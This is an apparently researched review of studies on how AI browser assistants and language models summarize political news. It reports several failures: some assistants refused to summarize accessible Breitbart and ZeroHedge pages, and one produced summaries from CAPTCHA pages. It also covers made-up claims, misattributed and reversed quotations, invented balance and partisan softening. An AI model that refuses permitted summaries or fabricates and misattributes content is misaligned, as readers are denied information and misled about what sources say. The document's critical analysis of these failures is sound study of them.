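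People could not rate every pairing of a summary with an opinion, so the researchers collected 4,500 sets of ratings from further participants and trained a small judge model on 3,600 of them. On the other 900, the judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That correlation is moderate, though much higher than the runner-up's, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 0.20. The shortfall for minority views is plausible and fits the earlier work, but its exact size is uncertain.

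Models don't always underrepresent minority viewpoints. *Fair or Framed?* examines 10,850 news articles that seven models wrote from sets of opinions. The models amplified a minority viewpoint when it was one they favored, but otherwise they followed the majority. This behavior may be weaker in summaries, because summarizing gives a model less freedom than writing a news article. Still, the finding suggests that a test should place each political side in the minority in turn, since a model might neglect one side when it is outnumbered and amplify another.

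When summarizing the European Parliament debates, the models represented English speakers more faithfully than people who spoke other languages. They also represented left-of-center parties better than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that this gap between parties came mainly from leaving speakers out rather than misrepresenting those included.

### Where the center goes

Huang and colleagues measured representation in several ways, including entity coverage, which is the share of the people, organizations and places named in the articles that also appear in the summary. A summary loses an entity if it replaces "Senator Hale" with "a politician", but not if it names Hale and drops every accusation against him. Entity coverage can therefore show that a summary left someone out, but not whether it kept what the articles said about them. Gemma 3 models had the highest entity coverage,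 and instructions to write fairly lowered it in all three model families.

Another measure, ratio fairness, compares the political mix of the articles with that of the summary. The team used AllSides' ratings of the publishers for the articles, and a classifier to estimate how much of the summary was left, center or right. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two mixes, which is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. If neighboring categories are one step apart, turning a mix of one-third each into half left and half right means moving one-sixth of the total one step left and one-sixth one step right, for a distance of one-third. Llama 3 models scored best on this measure. No family led on every measure, and within each family a medium-sized model generally did better overall than the largest.

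In a separate test, the team gave the models equal numbers of left, center and right articles. A proportional summary would be 33% centrist, but the classifier put the centrist share at 4% to 22%, depending on the model. The summaries by the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 were 48% left, 48% right and 4% center.

Kennedy and colleagues, by contrast, found that models drift toward centrist wording. Both results can be true, because one concerns a summary's tone and the other concerns whose content it includes. For example, the sentence "Democrats say the bill abandons the poor, while Republicans say it punishes drivers" is worded even-handedly, but both claims are partisan. A judge instructed to disregard the views of quoted people, as Xia and colleagues' judge was, would probably rate the sentence centrist. A classifier without that instruction could reasonably label it a mix of left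 and right. A summary containing this sentence might also have no room for a centrist outlet's account of what the bill costs and when it takes effect.

Huang and colleagues used the classifier to rate the summaries but relied on AllSides' ratings of the publishers for the originals, which also weakens the finding. A classifier that rarely labels any text centrist would produce the same low figures even if the summaries preserved the mix perfectly. Running it on the original articles would show how often it labels them centrist, which would be a better baseline than 33%.

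### When the assistant refuses

When a model refuses to summarize a page, the reader receives none of the source's claims. Xia and colleagues considered including Breitbart, a right-wing news site, and ZeroHedge, a financial and political blog. They dropped both because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages, even though the articles were accessible. On Breitbart pages, Comet answered that it could not access the page because of the user's or organization's settings.

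The cause of the refusals is unclear. The blocks that many publishers place on AI companies' crawlers, which collect web pages, probably don't explain them. *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that AI browsers look to a website like ordinary people using Chrome. Comet and OpenAI's browser, Atlas, both retrieved a subscriber-only article from MIT Technology Review, although the magazine had blocked both companies' crawlers.

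Comet's message suggests another explanation. According to Perplexity's help page *My organization has restricted Comet*, an organization's administrators can disable the assistant on chosen websites. But these controls are for enterprise customers, and Xia and colleagues used Comet without a subscription. Perplexity may show the same message for websites that the company itself blocks, either under its own policy or at a publisher's request.

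AI companies seem to make decisions of this kind. CJR found that Atlas avoided reading articles from publishers that were suing OpenAI, while Comet did not. When the reporters asked Atlas to summarize a New York Times article, it instead summarized coverage by The Guardian, The Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press. That may be an adequate substitute when the article is about a widely reported event, but if it were an opinion column, the summary would replace the author's argument with other people's reporting.

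The technology commentator Siegler found that ChatGPT would summarize a New York Times article if he pasted in the text. The same test would help explain the Breitbart refusals. If an assistant summarizes the pasted text, the block applies to the website. If it still refuses, the content is the likelier cause. All the audit's requests went through a single IP address, so repeating the test with another account and internet connection would show whether local settings were responsible. A right-wing outlook alone is unlikely to have triggered the refusals, because the browsers summarized both Fox News and One America News. One America News has the lowest quality rating of any rated outlet in the audit.

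Some people want models to refuse to summarize certain texts. Participants in *Policy Maps* (2024) wrote 24 rules for a model that summarizes text, including "Don't summarize disinformation" and "Block sexual harassment summaries". Four added blocks or warnings on sensitive topics to protect the model from controversy or apparent bias, since readers might mistake an opinion in the source for the model's own. Clear attribution would address much of that worry without hiding the text. One participant wanted the model to warn users about violent threats rather than block them, which seems wise because people have good reason to want to know about threats they receive.

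Refusals can also make a summarizer look better than it is. Suppose an assistant refuses to summarize 100 of 1,000 articles and keeps the main claim in 810 of the other 900. A study that excludes refusals would report a success rate of 90%, but the assistant keeps the main claim in only 81% of all the articles. If the refused articles are the most inflammatory ones, the study also leaves out the hardest cases.

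### How little inflammatory material researchers have tested

Even without the refusals, the browser audit has few extreme articles. The judge rated 15 of its 13,777 articles as far left and 199 as far right, together 1.6% of the total. Fifteen articles are too few for any firm conclusion. If summaries softened five of them, the observed rate would be 33%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 62%.

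The far-right articles are somewhat more informative. Only 30 of Edge's summaries, 58 of Chrome's and 140 of Comet's were labeled far-right. Comet produced almost as many right-leaning summaries overall as there were right-leaning articles, so its 30% drop in far-right labels suggests that summaries can weaken a strong slant even when they keep the general leaning. But these articles still come from established outlets, and the results could be quite different for an openly racist website or a militant group's newsletter.

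The audit also removed 403 items that contained only video or podcasts. The other large tests have similar limits. PoliSum contains passages by published commentators that The Flip Side's editors selected, and FairNews contains articles from established news publishers. The broadcast interviews that Alessa and colleagues used came from NPR and CNN, and are very different from an angry call-in show.

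Few, if any, published studies seem to examine how faithfully language models summarize hate speech, extremist material, talk radio or political podcasts. Results from milder texts are the best guide available, but they may not carry over. An assistant could soften a hateful sermon as it would an angry article, or it could refuse to summarize it.

The closest work on spoken material is *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), in which five small models wrote 100-word summaries of video transcripts. The study deliberately added political bias and tested ways to remove it, so it doesn't show what models omit under ordinary conditions. The transcripts were also short, averaging 1,147 words, or about eight minutes of speech. A three-hour radio show would run to roughly 27,000 words, with far more material in the middle for a model to miss. The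 models also received only text, which doesn't convey a host's mocking tone, and that tone can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

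## Invented balance, added context and misattributed statements

Models also add material that is not in the source, such as the supporters in the transit-bill summary. They can add an opposing view, a vague "debate", a correction or a background fact, or attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Some additions are legitimate, so it helps to sort them before counting them.

### Additions that mislead and additions that don't

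Each sentence below could appear in a summary of the transit column.

| Sentence in the summary | What the model added | Faithful to the column? |
|---|---|---|
| "Supporters say the bill will modernize the network." | An opposing view | No, this is invented balance |
| "The bill has prompted heated debate." | A debate without named participants | No, this is invented balance |
| "The columnist says Hale took $20,000." | A silent correction of her $200,000 | No, even if $20,000 is right |
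| "The columnist says Hale, who chairs the transport committee, took $200,000." | A background fact | No, because she never mentioned the committee |
| "Transit experts say the bill cuts 40 routes." | The wrong speaker | No, this is an attribution error |
| "The columnist concedes that the bill funds bridge repair." | Nothing | Yes |
| "Note from outside the column: Hale's office says the donations were legal." | A marked editor's note | Yes |

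The background fact about the committee may be true, but adding it makes the columnist's charge more serious than the one she wrote, because it suggests what the road builders were paying for.

The editor's note is acceptable because its label separates it from the column. "The columnist says Hale took $200,000, which his office calls legal" would not be acceptable, because a reader would assume that the columnist had reported Hale's defense and would think her fairer than she was.

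If a columnist opposes a bill and concedes only that it would help repair bridges, a summary should include that concession. A model can exaggerate it by writing "The columnist acknowledges the bill's benefits," which implies that she partly approves of the bill.

Quoted opponents are a harder case because a model can create false balance without inventing anything. Suppose another columnist quotes Hale's claim that hardly anyone rides the cancelled buses, then prints figures showing that the buses are full. A summary could read, "Hale says few people ride the buses, but the columnist disagrees." Hale's claim really is in the column, but the summary omits the evidence against it and reports only a disagreement.

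### What the browser audit found

Xia and colleagues checked all the summaries in their browser audit for unsupported content. GPT-5.5 split each summary into self-contained sentences and labeled each one as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or unverifiable, meaning the article neither confirms nor rules it out. A sentence failed if it contained even one unsupported fact.

| Browser | Supported | Unverifiable | Contradicted | Summaries with every sentence supported |
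|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 9.9% | 1.8% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 14.3% | 2.4% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 14.7% | 2.5% | 26.5% |

Edge had the best average accuracy, but Comet produced more summaries without any errors. When a Comet summary did have at least one unsupported sentence, though, the article supported only about 71% of its sentences on average, compared with 84% for Edge. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics. Edge's accuracy, for example, was 88.5% for left-leaning outlets, 88.4% for centrist ones and 88.0% for right-leaning ones.

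These labels depend on judgment. GPT-5.5 agreed with human labels on 94% of 880 sentences, but when two people independently labeled 269 of those sentences, they agreed on only 87%. They disagreed on the other 13%, which is not much smaller than the share of sentences that failed the check.

One annotator then read the 880 sentences, which came from 90 summaries of 30 articles, and sorted the errors by type. The annotator found 19 contradicted sentences and 144 unverifiable ones.

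| Type of error | Contradicted sentences | Unverifiable sentences | Share of all 880 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution error | 11 (57.9%) | 40 (27.8%) | 5.8% |
| Overclaiming or overinterpretation | 0 | 37 (25.7%) | 4.2% |
| Inaccurate wording | 6 (31.6%) | 21 (14.6%) | 3.1% |
| Text from elsewhere on the page | 0 | 19 (13.2%) | 2.2% |
| Accurate background | 0 | 19 (13.2%) | 2.2% |
| Made-up claim | 1 (5.3%) | 8 (5.6%) | 1.0% |
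| Correction of the article | 1 (5.3%) | 0 | 0.1% |

Some of these additions are harmless in ordinary news. One summary added that the Sensex and the Nifty are Indian stock indexes, which is true and useful. Another included the location of a fire, taken from the title of a video embedded in the page. But a page on a partisan website may be full of headlines about other scandals, and a model that draws on them could add an accusation that the article doesn't make.

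Overinterpretation matters more when the source is partisan. In one case, an article reported that officials seemed to have picked books for removal by keyword. The summary added that the keywords concerned gender and diversity "rather than academic merit", which the article had only implied. A columnist who insinuates something has often deliberately avoided saying it, so a summary that spells it out attributes to her an accusation she didn't make.

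Made-up claims were rare but could be politically significant. One article reported that Donald Trump would not give a start date for immigration raids or name the target cities. The summary added that this was "due to security concerns", a respectable motive that the article neither stated nor implied. Another summary mentioned a Michigan case about "fake electors", although the article covered only Trump's trial in Manhattan.

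Each of the nine made-up claims was in a different summary, so fabrication affected about 1% of sentences but 10% of summaries. The rate for summaries is closer to what a reader experiences. With only 90 summaries, the true rate for summaries could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

The accuracy figures also exclude a more extreme failure, in which a website showed a CAPTCHA (a test that blocks automated visitors) instead of the article and the assistant returned a plausible summary anyway. Xia and colleagues identified these summaries by comparing screenshots with the responses, and discarded 628 from Chrome but only seven each from Edge and Comet. They don't explain where the content came from. The assistant could have used the headline or other coverage, or guessed.

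### How two people come to share an accusation

Attribution errors were the most common type in the hand analysis. According to Xia and colleagues, they often arise when a model combines claims by different people. If an article reports that A said X and B said Y, the summary may read "A and B said X and Y."

Suppose an invented news report contains two sentences: "Ortiz, a union leader, said Hale took bribes. Lin, an economist, said the bill cuts 40 routes." A model could merge them as follows:

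1. It drops the descriptions of the speakers, leaving "Ortiz said" and "Lin said".
2. It joins the speakers, producing "Ortiz and Lin said".
3. It completes the sentence with both claims: "Ortiz and Lin said Hale took bribes and the bill cuts 40 routes."

When a source attributes a different claim to each of two speakers, a summary that merges them into one sentence can attribute both claims to both speakers. Two of the four attributions are then false. With three speakers and three claims, six of nine would be false. Every name and claim in the merged sentence also appears in the source, so a reader who skims the source to check the summary may miss the error.

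The error hardly matters when the statements are mild, such as when a summary credits Lin with saying that the vote is on Tuesday. But here Lin appears to accuse a senator of a crime, which could damage Lin's reputation or expose her to a lawsuit. The accusation also looks stronger than it was, because a reader who would discount the word of a union leader fighting the bill now sees an economist backing him up.

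Merging doesn't even save space here. "Ortiz said Hale took bribes, and Lin said the bill cuts 40 routes" has 13 words, the same as the merged version.

In one of the audit's real examples, a summary reported that "rights advocates and local officials" expected around 200 immigration agents to begin pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago. In the article, the number of agents and the time of day came from one advocate. The officials had said only that sweeps were expected in several cities. The summary therefore attributed one advocate's details to local officials as well, which gave those details the authority of local government.

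### Quotations that reverse the speaker's view

A model can also attribute to someone the opposite of what they believe. Junho Yoo and Youhyun Shin measured this in *Fair or Framed?*, though their models wrote news articles rather than summaries. Each model received ten short interview statements on a political topic, some left-leaning and some right-leaning, each under an invented name. In one example, Hannah's statement was right-leaning, but the article quoted her in support of left-leaning policies.

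GPT-4o compared each person's original position with the one in the article. The share of quotations that reversed the speaker's stance ranged from 33.2% for GPT-4o to 38.4% for GPT-3.5-turbo. All seven models produced more reversals from blunt statements than from hinted ones, but this comparison uses raw counts, and the models may have quoted blunt statements more often.

There is little reason to expect rates like these in summaries. Yoo and Shin stress that the models were told to quote people verbatim and mark any paraphrase. But the instructions also cast the model as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage", and allowed it to "combine, reorder, or rewrite statements to fit your stance". Following all of these instructions could easily lead a model to change Hannah's view as part of the job. The models are also old now.

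The scoring leaves some doubt too. Two people checked GPT-4o's labels on 150 articles and agreed with it almost perfectly, but one model had written all of those articles, and all were about immigration. A reversal could also mean either that the model rewrote Hannah's statement or that it attributed someone else's statement to her. The second error seems more likely to carry over to summaries of debates and panel shows, where a model has to keep track of what each of many speakers said.

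Rewriting a single text is closer to summarizing, and the results for it vary widely. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares opinion texts written by people with versions generated by language models. In one set of results, on abortion, a classifier labeled the stance as reversed in 1.69% of the texts in favor and 16.64% of the texts against. Some of these reversals may be classifier errors.

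### Studies of assistants that answer news questions

Two studies by public broadcasters tested assistants on a different task, finding sources and combining them into an answer. In December 2024, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use BBC sources where possible. Press Gazette reports that the BBC lifted its usual block on the companies' access to its websites for the test, and that BBC journalists with expertise in each subject rated the answers.

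The journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. According to The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries*, 19% of answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. Of the quotations credited to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the cited article.

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) extended the test to 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. The broadcasters collected answers in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers to the same 30 questions. The BBC also compared its results from the two rounds. The table gives the share of answers with a significant problem.

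| Problem | BBC, first round (362 answers) | BBC, second round (237 answers) | All broadcasters, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% | 14% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 12% | 3% | 6% |

The BBC's figures improved even though it tested paid versions of several assistants in the first round and free versions of all four in the second. The two rounds used different questions and somewhat different methods, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

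Sourcing was the largest problem across the 22 broadcasters, with significant faults in 31% of answers. Gemini accounted for much of this, with such faults in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the other three assistants. It often credited claims to a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. When asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini wrote that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of human-caused climate change, but it cited no CBC pages. Reviewers at the Canadian broadcaster could find such statements only in interviews with experts, so Gemini had apparently presented an interviewee's opinion as CBC's position.

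Direct quotations, whose wording readers have most reason to trust, were sometimes unreliable. Of the 1,053 answers that contained them, 12% had significant problems with the quotations, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity softened a quotation from the union leader Sharon Graham. She had said that her members could not afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation", but Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" of the same amount "without any compensation".

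Other quotations were accurate but attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair", though the article it cited correctly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. When a user asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity repeated a joke from a satirical Radio France column as fact, saying that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostility.

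Xia and colleagues argue that their audit "revises the pessimistic picture" from these studies, since browsers got about 83% of sentences right. But that figure counts sentences, while the broadcasters counted whole answers. In the audit, 73.5% of summaries contained at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support. In the broadcasters' study, 81% of answers had a problem of some kind, including minor ones. The studies used different standards, so these two figures don't show that the tasks are equally error-prone. Summarizing an open page plausibly causes fewer serious errors than searching for sources and combining them, but testing that would require the same reviewers to grade both tasks by the same rules.

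### Debates that the author never held

Invented balance is much harder to quantify. None of these studies gives a rate for it, so the evidence consists of examples.

In the clearest example of invented balance, Comet described an article as arguing that blaming Trump "is misleading", while Edge described it as discussing "whether Trump is responsible". Xia and colleagues found this example while reading 15 sets of summaries to understand why Edge's were so neutral. The word "whether" was enough to suggest a debate, even though Edge did not invent an opponent or a quotation.

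Edge also wrote that the author argues a critic's account "oversimplifies key facts". This keeps some of the argument but weakens it, because it allows that the criticism may be partly right, whereas calling it misleading would tell readers not to believe it. A sentence-by-sentence check could easily pass Edge's version, because an article arguing that Trump is not responsible does, in a sense, discuss whether he is.

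The EBU and BBC report includes two related cases, both in answers about whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute. Copilot added an opposing view without naming who held it, saying that "other sources emphasize that context is crucial". The page it cited from the German broadcaster ZDF was a photo gallery that did not specifically address the question. Perplexity found nothing about the gesture on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster and treated the lack of coverage as a denial, concluding that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

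The audit's hand analysis is weak evidence about how often models invent balance when summarizing opinion columns. Only nine of the 90 summaries contained a made-up claim, a category that would probably include an invented supporter of the transit bill. But a classifier labeled only about 7% of the audit's articles as mainly opinion or personal experience, so a typical sample of 30 articles would include about two of them. Most of the others were presumably news reports, which often quote both sides already, making a model less likely to invent an opposing view. The analysis also had no separate category for opposing views, and it might not have counted a vague phrase such as "discusses debate over a transit bill" as an error.

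The broadcasters' criteria are even less suited to detecting invented balance. Reviewers judged whether each answer gave enough context or "relevant perspectives" for a non-expert to understand the issue, so an answer could lose marks for presenting only one side. That standard is sensible for questions about the news, but adding the other side to a summary of one column misrepresents the columnist. A company that trained its assistant to meet this standard could make its summaries of opinion columns less faithful, unless the assistant learned to treat summary requests differently from news questions.

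## Whether the distortions favour one political side

A summarizer is politically asymmetric if it treats comparable sources differently depending on which side they take. Suppose two transit columns are identical except that Senator Hale is a Democrat in one and a Republican in the other. If a model writes that the columnist accuses the Democrat of selling out riders but only "raises concerns" about the Republican, it has favored the Republican.

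Published articles rarely come in pairs that differ only in their politics, so researchers usually compare how often summaries soften left-leaning and right-leaning articles. A gap between those rates doesn't prove that the model treats the two sides differently. Suppose a model softens praise of a politician 50% of the time and criticism 20% of the time, whatever the party. If 60% of right-leaning articles are mainly praise and 40% mainly criticism, the model will soften 38% of them (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%). If 20% of left-leaning articles are mainly praise and 80% mainly criticism, it will soften 26% of them. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of praise and criticism. Equal rates could likewise hide a bias against the side whose articles are harder to soften.

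Partisan media seem to differ in their rhetoric. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, used language models to score 408,464 American news episodes from 2013 to 2025. Fox News reinforced Republican views more than it attacked Democratic ones, while MSNBC and CNN attacked Republican views more than they supported Democratic ones. Fox News also used the most inflammatory language. More than 90% of its episodes leaned conservative, whereas about 55% of MSNBC's and 30% of CNN's leaned liberal. The main results held when Dutta and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other models of differing political leanings. A summarizer that toned down all praise and insults could therefore change Fox's transcripts more than MSNBC's without preferring either party.

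### Praise and criticism of the two parties

In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labelled each text's stance toward Democrats and its stance toward Republicans as positive, neutral or negative. It agreed with a human annotator on 92% of the labels for Democrats and 82% for Republicans. The table shows how often each browser's summary had a weaker stance or slant than the article.

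| Article | Number | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 53% | 28% | 19% | 33.3% |
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 34% | 30% | 21% | 28.3% |

Summaries appear to soften text that favors Republicans more often than text that favors Democrats. They softened praise of Republicans more often than praise of Democrats (41.2% against 34.9%), though the difference was statistically significant only in Edge. They also softened criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans (33.3% against 22.6%), and that difference was significant in all three browsers. The widest gap in the averages, between pro-Republican articles (41.2%) and anti-Republican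 ones (22.6%), is a less fair comparison because it sets praise against criticism.

Edge softened the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet showed no significant gap between the two sides.

To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles, five for each stance, and their 60 summaries. They concluded that praise is easier to neutralize than criticism. Writers often convey praise through positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary can drop while keeping the facts. For example, a summary can easily reduce a flattering profile of Hale to a list of his bills. Criticism is more often the substance of the article, so a summary can't neutralize a column about Hale's $200,000 without losing the column's main point.

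This account alone predicts a similar gap for Democrats, but the summaries softened pro-Democratic and anti-Democratic articles at almost the same rate. Xia and colleagues therefore add that anti-Republican articles tend to consist entirely of criticism, while criticism of Democrats is more often a side theme in an article that praises Republicans. They report that 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

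That difference in overlap is probably too small to explain the whole 11-point gap between criticism of Democrats and criticism of Republicans. If criticism of one party were 40 percentage points more likely to weaken when the article also praises the other party, the 13-point difference in overlap would account for about five points of the gap (0.13 × 40). To account for the whole gap, criticism would have to be more than 80 points more likely to weaken in those articles. Twenty articles are also a small basis for generalizing about how partisan writers praise and attack, although Dutta and colleagues found a similar contrast on television.

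### Comparing the totals

GPT-5.2 labeled 30.5% of the articles anti-Republican but only 6.1% pro-Republican. Because rare labels are the likeliest to disappear on rescoring, labeling errors alone would make praise of Republicans look more fragile. Comparing totals avoids most of this problem, and the audit's counts give these net changes:

| Label | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | −44% | −22% | −14% |
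| Anti-Republican | −20% | −19% | −15% |
| Pro-Democratic | −16% | −17% | −5% |
| Anti-Democratic | −33% | −25% | −22% |
| Right-leaning | −48% | −14% | 0% |
| Left-leaning | −25% | −21% | −9% |

The gap between pro-Republican and anti-Republican articles almost disappears in Chrome and Comet. The rarity of pro-Republican articles therefore likely explains some of the difference between 41.2% and 22.6%.

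The like-for-like comparisons are more reliable. In every browser, praise of Republicans fell more than praise of Democrats, and criticism of Democrats fell more than criticism of Republicans. However, the gaps in Chrome and Comet are modest, and slant moved in the opposite direction, as left-leaning texts declined more than right-leaning ones. For Chrome, the stance labels are therefore only weak evidence of favoring Democrats, and the slant labels are only weak evidence of favoring conservatives.

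Edge is different, because all its comparisons point the same way and the gaps are large.

### Why Edge stands out

All three browsers summarized the same articles, so the articles alone can't explain why only Edge weakened right-leaning slant much more often than left-leaning slant. After Xia and colleagues statistically adjusted for topic, article length and the outlet's leaning, the extra softening of right-leaning articles was still significantly larger in Edge than in Chrome.

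Edge's assistant usually began its summaries with "Here is a clear, concise summary of", but in 3.5% of them it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise". It did this for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles (about 55) and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones (about 14). This suggests that something in pro-Republican text makes the assistant more likely to aim for neutrality. The "neutral" opening can't be the main cause of the softening, though, since Edge softened about 440 pro-Republican articles.

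The imbalance may have a less political explanation. Edge softened anger far more than the other browsers did, and right-leaning articles may contain more of the wording it tends to remove. If so, readers would still get lopsided summaries, but Microsoft would need to change how Edge handles heated language rather than how it handles Republicans. The audit could not separate the effects of Copilot's model, Microsoft's hidden instructions and its safety rules. The team also ran Edge with an institutional subscription, to get higher usage limits, and did not test whether the consumer version behaves the same way.

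### Topics that shift left or right

A summarizer could treat the two sides equally on average but favor the left on one topic and the right on another. To check for this, Xia and colleagues calculated a "partisan shift" for each of 19 topics:

partisan shift = (p(L→N) − p(R→N)) + (p(N→R) − p(N→L))

L, N and R stand for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning. p(L→N) is the share of left-leaning articles that received a neutral summary, and the other terms work the same way. The first bracket is positive if left-leaning articles lose their slant more often than right-leaning ones. The second is positive if neutral articles gain a right-leaning slant more often than a left-leaning one. The total is therefore positive when summaries of the topic move to the right and negative when they move to the left.

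On immigration, 16% of left-leaning articles and 36% of right-leaning ones received neutral summaries. Among neutral articles, 2% received a right-leaning summary and 10% a left-leaning one. The shift is (0.16 − 0.36) + (0.02 − 0.10) = −0.28, a move to the left. The same calculation gives −0.17 for gender and diversity policy and −0.13 for abortion.

On other topics, the summaries shifted to the right. On Israel and the Middle East, 45% of left-leaning articles received neutral summaries, compared with 33% of right-leaning ones, so the first bracket is +0.12. On guns, the figures were 36% and 28%, so it is +0.08. Summaries on religion and the economy also shifted right, with smaller gaps in the first bracket.

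Xia and colleagues note that these shifts resemble what political scientists call issue ownership, the public's association of an issue with the party it trusts more to handle it. The summaries moved left on abortion and gender, which are usually considered Democratic issues, and right on national security, guns, religion and the economy, which are usually considered Republican issues. Immigration doesn't fit, because it is traditionally a Republican issue and was among the topics that shifted furthest left. The team noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and some topics have few articles. The audit contains only 162 articles about guns. If 40 of them leaned left, a gap of eight percentage points would amount to about three articles.

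The formula can also produce a shift when nothing has changed. Suppose that of 1,000 articles on one topic, 300 lean left, 100 lean right and 600 are neutral. A judge mislabels 10% of the partisan articles as neutral, 5% of the neutral ones as left-leaning and another 5% as right-leaning. The "summaries" are again exact copies, and the judge's errors are independent.

1. On the first pass, the judge labels 300 articles left-leaning (270 correctly), 120 right-leaning (90 correctly) and 580 neutral.
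2. On the second pass, it calls 54 of the 300 neutral (18%) and 36 of the 120 neutral (30%).
3. It also relabels 54 of the 580 neutral articles as left-leaning (9.3%) and 36 as right-leaning (6.2%).
4. The partisan shift is (0.18 − 0.30) + (0.062 − 0.093) = −0.15.

The copies appear to have moved left because left-leaning articles outnumbered right-leaning ones, so a right-leaning label was more likely to be a mistake. Independent errors exaggerate this effect, but the apparent shift of −0.15 is close to the figures for abortion and gender and about half the figure for immigration. A shift on any topic is convincing only if it is clearly larger than the shift the judge would produce by scoring the original articles twice.

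### Swapping one politician for another

Researchers who compare naturally occurring articles can never be sure that the articles are comparable. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert warn that biases in the input documents can confound an analysis of social bias in general in the summaries, and they propose generating controlled inputs. A swap experiment does this by changing only one detail of a text, such as a name.

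In an early political example, *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) collected news articles from 2020 and 2021, including 157,648 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced one name with the other in each article, then had four systems that predate today's chatbots summarize both versions. They also substituted Barack Obama and George W. Bush to check whether the results were specific to Trump and Biden. Of the four systems, PreSumm was extractive, while Pegasus, BART and ProphetNet were abstractive.

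When the names of presidents were swapped in the same article, the abstractive systems named Trump less often than the others. They also used the word "administration" less often in summaries about him, as if he were acting alone rather than as the head of a government. Most of the systems associated Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The summaries differed most when the article was mainly about the politician whose name was swapped.

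Zhou and Tan reject the interpretation that these summaries are "anti-Trump/anti-conservative". That seems right, because being named less often can help or hurt a politician, depending on whether the article is about an indictment or a peace deal. The paper also reports the direction and statistical significance of the differences but not their size, and with more than 100,000 pairs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

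Some of the results may have a non-political cause. The three abstractive systems learned to summarize from CNN and Daily Mail articles published between 2007 and 2015. Biden was vice president for most of that period and Trump held no office, so the systems may have been repeating old job titles.

Swapping names can also make an article false. If Biden's name replaces Trump's in an article about Trump's 2020 campaign rallies, a model may respond to the implausibility rather than to the change of party. An invented politician such as Hale avoids this problem because the model has no prior knowledge of him for the text to contradict.

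### Swapping the name of the outlet

A news outlet's name can also signal a political side. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the same articles with different outlet names attached. They used nine outlets, three each rated left, center and right by AllSides, including HuffPost, BBC News and Breitbart.

When asked to label an article's politics, all six main models tended to move their labels toward the named outlet's known leaning. Invented names, such as "Patriot's Chronicle", could also move the labels. The labels were easiest to move for articles without a strong slant of their own.

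The effect on summaries was much weaker. Park and Kim had five models summarize articles under the different outlet names, and a classifier scored the summaries from 0 (left) to 2 (right). Only Gemma 2's average scores matched the outlets' order, at 0.69 for left-leaning names, 0.72 for centrist ones and 0.76 for right-leaning ones. The other four models' summaries scored higher under both left-leaning and right-leaning names than under centrist ones, which is hard to interpret as a pull toward the outlet's side. All the averages are multiples of 1/90, so each probably comes from 90 summaries. If so, Gemma 2's gap between left-leaning and right-leaning names is equivalent to six summaries moving by one category.

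The team also measured how the summaries portrayed people and organizations. For one model, Mistral Small, adding an outlet name changed the share portrayed negatively by an average of about 16 percentage points. But in five-sentence summaries, the change was almost identical for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning names. The models chose their words with some randomness, so two summaries of the same article would differ even without an outlet name. Comparing two summaries made without a name would show how much of the 16-point change came from the name.

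Changing the credited outlet still altered some individual summaries noticeably. When Gemma 2 summarized an article about a speech by Obama, it wrote that he had "cast Trump as a threat" if the article was credited to HuffPost, but omitted this if the same article was credited to Breitbart. Llama 3.3 added a note that one article mislabeled as Breitbart's did not seem to come from that outlet.

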